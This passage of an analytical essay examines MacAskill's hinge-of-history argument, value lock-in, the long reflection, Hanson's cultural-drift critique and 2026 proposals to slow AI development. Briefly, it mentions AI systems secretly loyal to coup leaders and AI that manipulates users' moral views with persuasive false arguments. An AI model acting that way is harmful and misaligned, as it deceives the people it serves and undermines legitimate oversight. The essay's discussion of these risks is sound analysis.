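Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a starting probability of about 1 in 2,000. But Ord thinks it is better to count lives than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that measure the coming century is about a twentieth as long as all of history so far, and the probability rises to about 5 percent. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5 percent. Starting from 5 or 2.5 percent, a Bayes factor between 2 and 5 would be enough to reach 10 percent.

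MacAskill objected that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have had to think there was a 50 percent chance that nobody would ever be stronger. He also objected that the probabilities don't add up to 1. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives them a total probability of only 3/4. His third objection was that the result depends on whether one starts counting at the origin of humans, of mammals or of industry. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, where the number of people is fixed and one person's strength doesn't prevent a later person from being stronger. He also thought the uniform prior proved too much, since it implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century.

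Ord admitted that his rule has a further problem. It implies that the event should probably have happened already. The chance of getting this far without one is 1 in 2,001 if we count in centuries, and about 1 in 20 if we count in lives.

The 5 percent figure is therefore hard to defend, but MacAskill's argument works only if we are nearly certain that Ord is wrong. If someone gives Ord's approach a weight of 10 percent and the uniform prior 90 percent, their combined prior is about 0.5 percent, and a Bayes factor of 22 raises it to 10 percent. As a commenter suggested, they should perhaps give Ord's approach less weight because no lock-in has happened yet. If we count in lives, the required factor would then be roughly 400. That is still a lot to expect from informal arguments, but it is far below 11 million.

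MacAskill accepts that earlier people are more likely to be influential. He prefers to treat this as evidence rather than build it into the prior, but said in the discussion that the choice makes little difference. In the later chapter, he calls Ord's proposal a red herring.

### Is it stranger to be influential or to be early?

Much of what seems suspicious about living at the most influential time in history already follows from expecting a vast future, because such a future would make us extraordinarily early. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, only about 1 in 1,000 of all people will have lived as early as we do. If a trillion trillion are to come, the share is about 1 in 10 trillion.

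Once they have, living at the decisive time is a much smaller extra coincidence. Suppose the future is decided during the lives of the first hundred billion or so people. Around 8 percent of them are alive now, so the chance that it happens in our time is about 1 in 12. It also seems fairly plausible, before looking at specific evidence, that early generations would have unusual power. A small population on one planet can die out, or agree on a single set of rules, far more easily than a civilisation spread across a galaxy.

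A commenter on the 2019 post listed three possible explanations for why we seem to be so early: we are extremely lucky, we are not really early, or early people have no special influence. We might not really be early if humanity's future is short, or if we are living in a computer simulation run by people much later in history. MacAskill discussed the simulation idea in the post, reasoning that later people would be especially keen to simulate the most important period of their past. Shulman answered that this wouldn't change much in practice, because simulated people can affect almost nothing beyond their own lives. Most of the good from acting as if this were the hinge of history would therefore still come from the people who really live at that time.

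MacAskill can fairly reply that we have different kinds of evidence for the two coincidences. Historians and archaeologists can roughly count how many people have lived so far, but nobody can observe that this century will decide the future. Bad reasoning could therefore still explain why people believe it will. The argument from earliness removes most of the reason for a low prior, but it doesn't address this worry.

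### From pivotal to influential

If AI permanently fixed the world's values this century and a vast future followed, this century would be pivotal, because events in it would settle the values of nearly everyone who will ever live. It would be influential only if people could affect the outcome and knew enough to improve it. If competition were bound to produce the same values whatever anyone did, for example, the century would be pivotal but nobody in it would have much influence.

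Ignorance is a weaker objection to the hypothesis than it first appears, because a time's influence is judged relative to other times. After a permanent lock-in, even brilliant, well-informed people couldn't change which values prevail. People in earlier centuries knew less than we do, as MacAskill himself argues. So if a permanent lock-in comes this century, people alive now could well be the most influential ever, however little they know. The main exceptions are if their efforts tend to do harm, or if later people face another decision of similar importance.

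Uncertainty about the date makes more of a difference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of permanent lock-in this century and, if it doesn't come, a 10 percent chance in the next. A unit of effort does 1 unit of good if people spend it in the century when lock-in happens, or 10 units if a century of learning has made them ten times better at spending it. Then:

spend this century: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1  
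save for next century: 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9

Saving does nine times as much good, even before the money earns any interest. If the chance of lock-in this century were 50 percent, saving and spending now would do equal good. So even if this century has a 10 percent chance of being pivotal, later people could still have more influence in expectation, provided they have learned a great deal by then.

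The hypothesis is also about individuals, which makes it more demanding than a claim about a century. Even if the million most influential people in history were all alive today, they would make up only about 1 in 8,000 people.

### Which claims about plasticity inherit the low prior?

The comparison with people a million years from now may not matter in practice, since nobody can reliably send them money. MacAskill therefore also considers a restricted hypothesis that covers only the next thousand years. He thinks similar arguments count against it but concedes that it is much more plausible.

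In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin argues that the prior is then no longer decisive. If altruists should spend their money in one particular 20-year period out of the next thousand years, the prior chance that we are in it is 2 percent. A Bayes factor of about 5 would raise that to 10 percent. Snodin also points out that people could soften the value lock-in view by supposing that lock-in will end after a moderately long time, and that the view would then no longer imply that people alive now are among the most influential ever.

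The low prior therefore applies to some versions of the plasticity claim much more than to others:

| Claim | Does the low prior apply? |
|---|---|
| The world's values can still change | No, because it doesn't rank the present against other times |
| Values are easier to change now than they will be after lock-in, whenever that comes | Only to the extent that it is surprising to be early |
| Lock-in comes this century but eventually ends | Partly, and less so the sooner it ends |
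| Permanent lock-in comes this century and a vast future follows | Yes, though much of the surprise is about being early |
| People alive now can do more good directly than almost anyone who will ever live | Yes, in full |
| Work on values should happen now rather than later in the next thousand years | Hardly, since the prior is about 1 in 50 |

MacAskill's case for working on values requires that lock-in would stop later generations from choosing their values, and that there is a reasonable chance of this happening soon enough to matter. It doesn't require that people alive now be the most influential in history. Someone who thinks people in a later century will probably have more influence can still care a great deal about a 10 percent chance that no later generation will be able to choose.

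### Do MacAskill's positions fit together?

*What We Owe the Future* sometimes comes very close to stating the hypothesis. In a passage that Charter quotes, MacAskill writes that "few people who ever live will have as much power" to influence the future for the better. If trillions of people are still to come, that puts us among the most influential people who will ever live. In the end notes, however, he claims only that the present is enormously influential.

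In his chapter, MacAskill argues against falling back on the weaker claim that our time is very influential, though perhaps not the most influential. He says the difference matters because if a later time will be more influential, the obvious strategy is to pass resources on to it. His advice to promote better values still mostly holds, since he counts recruiting altruists as a way of investing for later.

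His probabilities are harder to reconcile. In the book, he gives more than a 10 percent chance of value lock-in this century. In 2019, he gave at most a 1 percent chance that this was the most influential time. Both estimates can be right, because lock-in might not be permanent and later people might do more good in expectation. But he supports the 10 percent with the same kind of informal argument that he says can't overcome a tiny prior. To hold both views, he has to start with a much higher prior for a lock-in event than for this being the most influential time. He can do this, since he told Ord that these are different propositions, but it brings him much closer to Ord than the chapter suggests.

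In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill moves further away from the chapter. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. The falls in this and all later centuries can't add up to more than the whole variance, so at most two later centuries could see a fall as large. That would put the present century among the three most pivotal from now on, even if civilisation lasts for a million centuries.

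The essay also narrows the gap between a pivotal time and an influential one. In the chapter, MacAskill could say that people might be living at a decisive moment without knowing how to use it. In the essay, he argues that some effects of this century's events will predictably raise or lower the expected value of the future, so work on improving the future is worthwhile now. This doesn't imply that people today could do more good than their better-informed successors, but it is hard to reconcile with the chapter's claim that the arguments for lock-in are too weak to justify much confidence.

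### How he changed his mind

MacAskill has acknowledged that his view has shifted. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, under the heading "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history", he contrasted two ways of reasoning. Someone taking the "outside view" starts from how unlikely it is that any given time is special, and expects long-run trends to continue. Someone taking the "inside view" looks at what is driving events, such as the exponential spread of a virus, and accepts that it can break those trends.

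He said that since writing the piece he had informally tracked which approach predicted events better, and that the inside view had repeatedly done so. His examples were the early spread of Covid-19, the arrival of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. As a reason to think the next five or ten years are special, he said that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. In a summary of his essays from the same year, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing extinction*, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than 1 in 3.

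This evidence bears mainly on fishiness. If people who reason about underlying causes keep making good predictions, they are less likely to have fooled themselves. In the invented example above, cutting the chance of poor reasoning from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the odds against the hypothesis from about 110,000 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1. The hypothesis would still be unlikely unless the prior were also much higher than 1 in 100 million.

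The track record has weaknesses too. MacAskill said he wished he had kept it more formally, and successes are easier to remember than failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, whose record is better documented, don't share many of his views. According to Wiblin, Ord believes that people consistently make big mistakes about when AGI will arrive. Most importantly, every prediction on MacAskill's list came true or failed within a few years. Someone who forecast the price of solar panels well deserves some trust about AI in 2030, but much less about which events will still matter in a million years.

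## Would values be fixed before moral thinking had matured?

MacAskill thinks present values are probably wrong in ways most people can't yet see, and his main evidence is how often this has been true in the past.

For most of recorded history, people in most societies regarded slavery as normal, and anyone who objected looked ridiculous. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill says we "should aspire to be weirdos like" the abolitionist Benjamin Lay. He compares the mockery of abolitionists with the reaction people get today for worrying about pigs, chickens or people born thousands of years from now. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes MacAskill's interest in abolition as forward-looking, since he hopes people will extend their moral concern again, this time to future generations.

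His second reason is that luck had a lot to do with which values won. He told Patel that if the industrial revolution had happened in India instead of western Europe, there might be no large-scale factory farming, which he considers a moral atrocity. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, they now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, an ordinary moral view is enough to count this as a catastrophe.

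These two reasons are in slight tension. The judgment that people in 1700 were wrong about slavery depends on present values, and if luck produced those values, perhaps nobody should trust the judgment. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point when they call it trivial that values have historically moved towards modern ones. But the conclusion holds whether or not moral progress is real. If it is, it would be surprising if it had finished in this century, and if it isn't, there is no special reason to think present values are right.

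The argument also does not depend on factory farming in particular. Someone might think there is only a 10 percent chance that factory farming is a grave wrong, and the same chance for each of nine other common practices. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten is a grave wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

The remaining errors may also be harder to correct than past ones. Enslaved people, women and workers protested, went on strike and argued for themselves, but chickens and people who are never created can't. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though that servitude might still be wrong.

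### What would count as mature?

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. For them, moral thinking is mature once people have found the correct view, or come close. Antirealists deny that there is a correct view. MacAskill tends to use realist language, but thinks antirealists can share his worry by replacing the correct view with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". Someone's values are then immature if that person would give them up after learning the relevant facts, removing contradictions and thinking for long enough.

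This translation works better for one person than for a civilisation. If two people would still have different values after ideal reflection, an antirealist can't say that the world's values have matured for both of them. On the simplest antirealist view, "better" just means "what I prefer", so someone who is content with their present preferences has no reason to wait for moral thinking to mature.

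*The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests judging maturity by something closer to competence. It argues that people are not ready to build powerful AI because they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. One could roughly tell whether people had improved in these respects without first agreeing on answers to moral questions. But very competent people might still disagree about those answers, and someone would have to decide what to do if they did.

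### Would reflection lead people to agree?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would arrive at the correct moral view and want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts disagreed. These readers believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a great future, because the dictator would eventually work out what was good and then do it.

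Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and some moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreeing on them is weak evidence of shared goals. For example, one person might think only pleasant experiences make a life go well, while another thinks it matters whether people get what they want. Both would cure malaria, but with much better technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second might see as a terrible waste.

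Some agreement is also due to pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People may also agree because they have done very little moral reflection so far. Their views could diverge as they reflect more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

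On an antirealist view, even people with the same moral theory could reach very different conclusions. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. If they had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of twenty such questions, they would have only about a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all twenty.

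How much a single disagreement matters depends on whether MacAskill and Moorhouse are also right that only a narrow range of futures comes anywhere near the best. If they are, each utilitarian could see the other's ideal world as losing most of the value that was possible. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous world would already achieve most of that value can worry much less about such disagreements.

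If moral realism is true, people are more likely to agree about morality, but they may lack the motivation to find the correct view or act on it, because it might strike most of them as alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to find out what is wrong, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it, in which case everyone could accept the moral truth and ignore it.

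MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting mainly on the assumption that broad agreement is possible, because a person could probably do more good in a world where it is. If people will never agree, they argue, each person can achieve little even by gaining much more power. Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold would, by their own standards, improve the future by only about one part in a million.

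They see more hope in bargaining. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. The future could then go well even if only a small minority, perhaps one person in a million, held the correct moral view. But that minority would need some power to bargain with, and others could use threats against it. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless those who did care gave up their resources.

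These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In 2022 he put it at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He later raised that to nearly 10 percent, and after more analysis settled on 5 to 10 percent.

They also affect what people would lose if values were locked in early. If people would never agree however long they thought, waiting would not produce a consensus, and the main harm of fixing one group's values is that everyone else loses the chance to bargain. If everyone would eventually reach the right view, even rule by a dictator might be acceptable, provided the dictator kept an open mind. Delay is most valuable between these extremes, when reflection would improve many people's values, but only if nobody has already fixed values in place.

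### Could AI speed up reflection?

Moral thinking might mature much faster with AI. Bostrom has suggested that the human brain is so poorly suited to philosophy that even the greatest philosophers can barely do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that everyone will eventually be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. AI could also settle factual disputes and point out plain errors in reasoning. So even if AGI arrives early, values wouldn't necessarily become fixed too soon, because AGI could do centuries of thinking in a short time.

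But people would have to want this help and act on the results. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to act on it, and people may use AI in the same way. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may have no effect on them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

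Great wealth would not necessarily make people more interested in doing good either, even though people who already have everything they want for themselves should, in theory, spend the rest on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

AI could also distort reflection. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill worries that AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims faster than people can check them, or give great power to whoever first uses a very persuasive system. He still guesses that people will rely on AI advice too little rather than too much, partly because governments adopt new technology slowly. That may be true of governments, but ordinary users accepted most AI rewrites of their political opinions unedited and changed their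 moral judgments after talking to a chatbot. For them, relying too much seems at least as serious a risk.

MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He reasons that a slightly wrong way of thinking about morality can correct itself, whereas a slightly wrong moral view tends to preserve itself. But he doubts companies will build such systems, because they want predictable models that stay out of controversy.

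### What if present values are a lucky draw?

More change might make values worse. Patel suggested to MacAskill that if luck decides which values prevail, we should expect ours to be mediocre. MacAskill replied that they seem better than average, because history could easily have gone without feminism, liberalism, democracy or the abolition of slavery. Patel then asked whether a long reflection would be dangerous, since if moral change is a random walk and today's values are good by luck, another thousand years of change might move them back towards the average.

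A random walk wouldn't do that, because someone who is as likely to step uphill as downhill will, on average, end up at the same height. Patel's worry holds only if something pulls values back. Imagine that today's values score 7 out of 10, and that each generation closes a tenth of the gap between its own values and the level social forces favour. After ten generations, values will have fallen to about 5.7 if that level is 5, or risen to about 7.7 if it is 8.

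MacAskill answered that good arguments also influence moral change, so it isn't a random walk. But he calls this influence weak, and it might not be enough to raise the favoured level above 7. He hopes a long reflection would give reason and empathy more influence than they have now.

Anyone who thinks present values are unusually good has a reason to entrench the best of them. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* argues that the great gains in health, wealth and morals came only after the rise of liberal institutions such as free speech, secure property rights, religious tolerance and the rule of law. MacAskill himself thinks the world is more democratic than we should expect it to be if history were rerun. Leaving slavery an open question for the sake of moral exploration would then seem reckless. A permanent ban on slavery would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary,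 whereas a later government could do great harm by revoking a ban that wasn't permanent.

The hard part is choosing rights that later generations won't regret. The US Constitution shielded only a few provisions from amendment, and one of them stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Many slaveholders saw this as protecting their property rights. The provision had an end date, and Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. Even a permanent ban on slavery would need interpreting if companies came to own digital minds, because people would have to decide whether those minds were slaves.

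### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson later suggested, in *Our Big Oops*, what might pull values in a bad direction. He argues that cultures used to improve by natural selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease weeded out those with harmful customs. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, while the economy doubles in less than twenty years and people admire activists who push for changes that have little to do with survival.

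Hanson compares this drift to driving a car with poor steering too fast along a winding road. He thinks it is partly random and partly a return to human nature, as people whose ancestors had to be hard-working and self-controlled become lazier and more focused on the present.

Low birth rates are his clearest example. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling about every twenty years, would then dominate within a few centuries. A group of half a million people that kept doubling at this rate would number more than 16 billion after 300 years. But this projection assumes that present trends continue, and few groups grow at the same rate for that long or keep all their children as members.

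Benjamin Lay, MacAskill's model of a moral pioneer, looks very much like the activists Hanson blames. But MacAskill and Hanson judge cultures by different standards. Hanson asks whether a culture helps its members survive and multiply, which a slave society can do for centuries. He defends this standard by arguing that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs to have descendants. That is fair, but it makes survival only a minimum requirement for a good culture, and many terrible cultures would meet it.

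Hanson and MacAskill agree more about remedies. Hanson thinks dividing the world into many small, insular groups with very different cultures would help, though this would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation. MacAskill also wants more cultural and political diversity. But if Hanson is right about drift, people can't keep their options open just by waiting, because their values would keep changing while they deliberated, for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

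### The long reflection and the lock-in paradox

Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to a million years. In *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. They face almost no risk of extinction and don't try to settle the stars in the meantime. Toby Ord places the long reflection second of three stages, after humanity has made itself safe and before it sets out to achieve its potential. He compares the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity.

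Keeping values open to change until moral thinking has matured would require rules that are themselves hard to change. Otherwise one country could start settling the galaxy while the others were still debating. MacAskill accepts this "lock-in paradox" when he proposes limits on competition between nations. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him arguing that if nobody interfered, the ideologies that brought the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would win. He wants to protect institutions such as certain forms of free speech, so that better ideas can spread.

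The paradox isn't a contradiction, because a debating society can permanently guarantee everyone a turn to speak without deciding who wins. But such rules can also favour one side. For example, someone who thinks it is urgent to create as many happy lives as possible would see a 10,000-year ban on settling other stars as a victory for their opponents.

Hanson thinks the rules would have to go much further than that. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He says that preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and would deserve the name "world government". He adds that the reflection might never end, because people would get used to a static world of discussion, many would come to see it as ideal, and a small group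 could block the decision to end it forever if that required a strong consensus. He quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could run a joint philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

Ord wants only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, which is much less than a world government. This partly answers Hanson's objection, since banning a few specific acts is easier than stopping a culture from changing. But ordinary cultural change would then continue throughout the reflection, and people might end up with values shaped more by fashion or birth rates than by argument.

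Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, or will in future. A comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* raises the possibility that people deliberate well only because they have to compete, noting that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest or the fear of it. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises a similar concern, that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

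Some evidence favours deliberation. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision making* cites research in which people who took part in organised deliberation became more tolerant and better at processing information objectively. But results from well-run meetings may not hold for billions of people arguing for thousands of years, with much of the universe at stake. MacAskill himself now describes the long reflection as just one possible version of viatopia.

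### Who authorised anyone to shape future values?

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from anyone, living or unborn. He thinks this helps explain why longtermists provoke so much hostility. People feel indignant when others involve them in aims that their conscience rejects, and he expects many to find some of MacAskill's aims repugnant, including his views on human enhancement.

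Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads the book in nearly the opposite way, as advising people not to impose their own values on later generations, who will probably have more insight. A review in Prospect also supports MacAskill's emphasis on "meta-values" such as reason, reflection and empathy, rather than fixed positions on sex, politics or religion.

Schliesser finds an appeal to open-mindedness inadequate because many people don't want to be open-minded. He distinguishes preserving a variety of values, so that the best can emerge, from accepting that some people will always be closed-minded and averse to moral risk. A believer who is certain of the truth may see a society devoted to moral exploration as hostile to their faith.

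If this objection counted against persuasion, it would also count against Benjamin Lay's campaign against slavery, which nobody authorised, and against passing on values to children, who never agreed to them. The objection is much stronger against binding rules. To keep everyone from settling space for 10,000 years, some authority would have to coerce people who disagreed, including hundreds of generations who had no vote when the rules were made. MacAskill says in a footnote that his *Better Futures* essays don't discuss whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. Bargaining between moral views would partly answer Schliesser's objection, since closed-minded people could keep their values without having to defend them.

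### How could people keep their options open?

MacAskill's 2025 proposals are more modest than a worldwide reflection, and he expects many of them to turn out to be misguided. One is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson suggested this in a letter to Madison, arguing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

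MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It started with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill particularly recommends expiry dates for decisions about the rights of AI systems and the use of space, because nobody yet knows what the right decisions are. If AI makes society change very quickly, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

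One drawback of expiry dates is that good rules would expire too. Each renewal would give people a chance to abandon a right worth keeping, which supporters of entrenched rights want to avoid.

MacAskill also wants to prevent autocracy. He draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that leaders could stage a coup with AI systems personally, and perhaps secretly, loyal to them. To guard against this, developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. People who already live under autocracies would need ways to communicate that are hard to censor.

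MacAskill also proposes slowing the intelligence explosion, which would delay many important decisions at once. The United States and China each have a reason to speed up if they expect the other to, but he thinks most leaders would be frightened by an economy that doubled every six months. He argues that sharing would also be in their interest, since 80 percent of enormous gains is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of them and a 20 percent chance of nothing. A slowdown could also happen if one country got so far ahead that it could pause without being overtaken. He acknowledges that this could leave one country or company with far too much power, so it conflicts with his aim of preventing autocracy.

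### A six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

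The six-week pause in pretraining may delay AI's abilities by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the pause. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer, but Anthropic's other research continued while pretraining was paused.

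Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such waits on the arrival of superintelligence:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
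| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. They suggest that where a company pauses matters more than how long it pauses. A 14-day wait, if companies kept it up, would achieve more than a single six-week delay, because it would slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research.

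Even 126 days is very little time for moral argument, about 2 percent of the fifteen years it took American support for same-sex marriage to grow from around a quarter to a majority. But it would be unfair to call the delay a failure for that reason, because Anthropic was trying to make its model safer, not to give people time to debate their values.

Lifland thinks AI development would have to slow for many years to make the risks from AI very small. Since the United States is not nearly that many years ahead of China, he believes such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement, and he wants companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An agreement that lasted for years would need inspectors to track chips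 and researchers in both countries. Anyone who wants that much time for moral thinking to mature would therefore have to accept at least some of the central power that Hanson fears.
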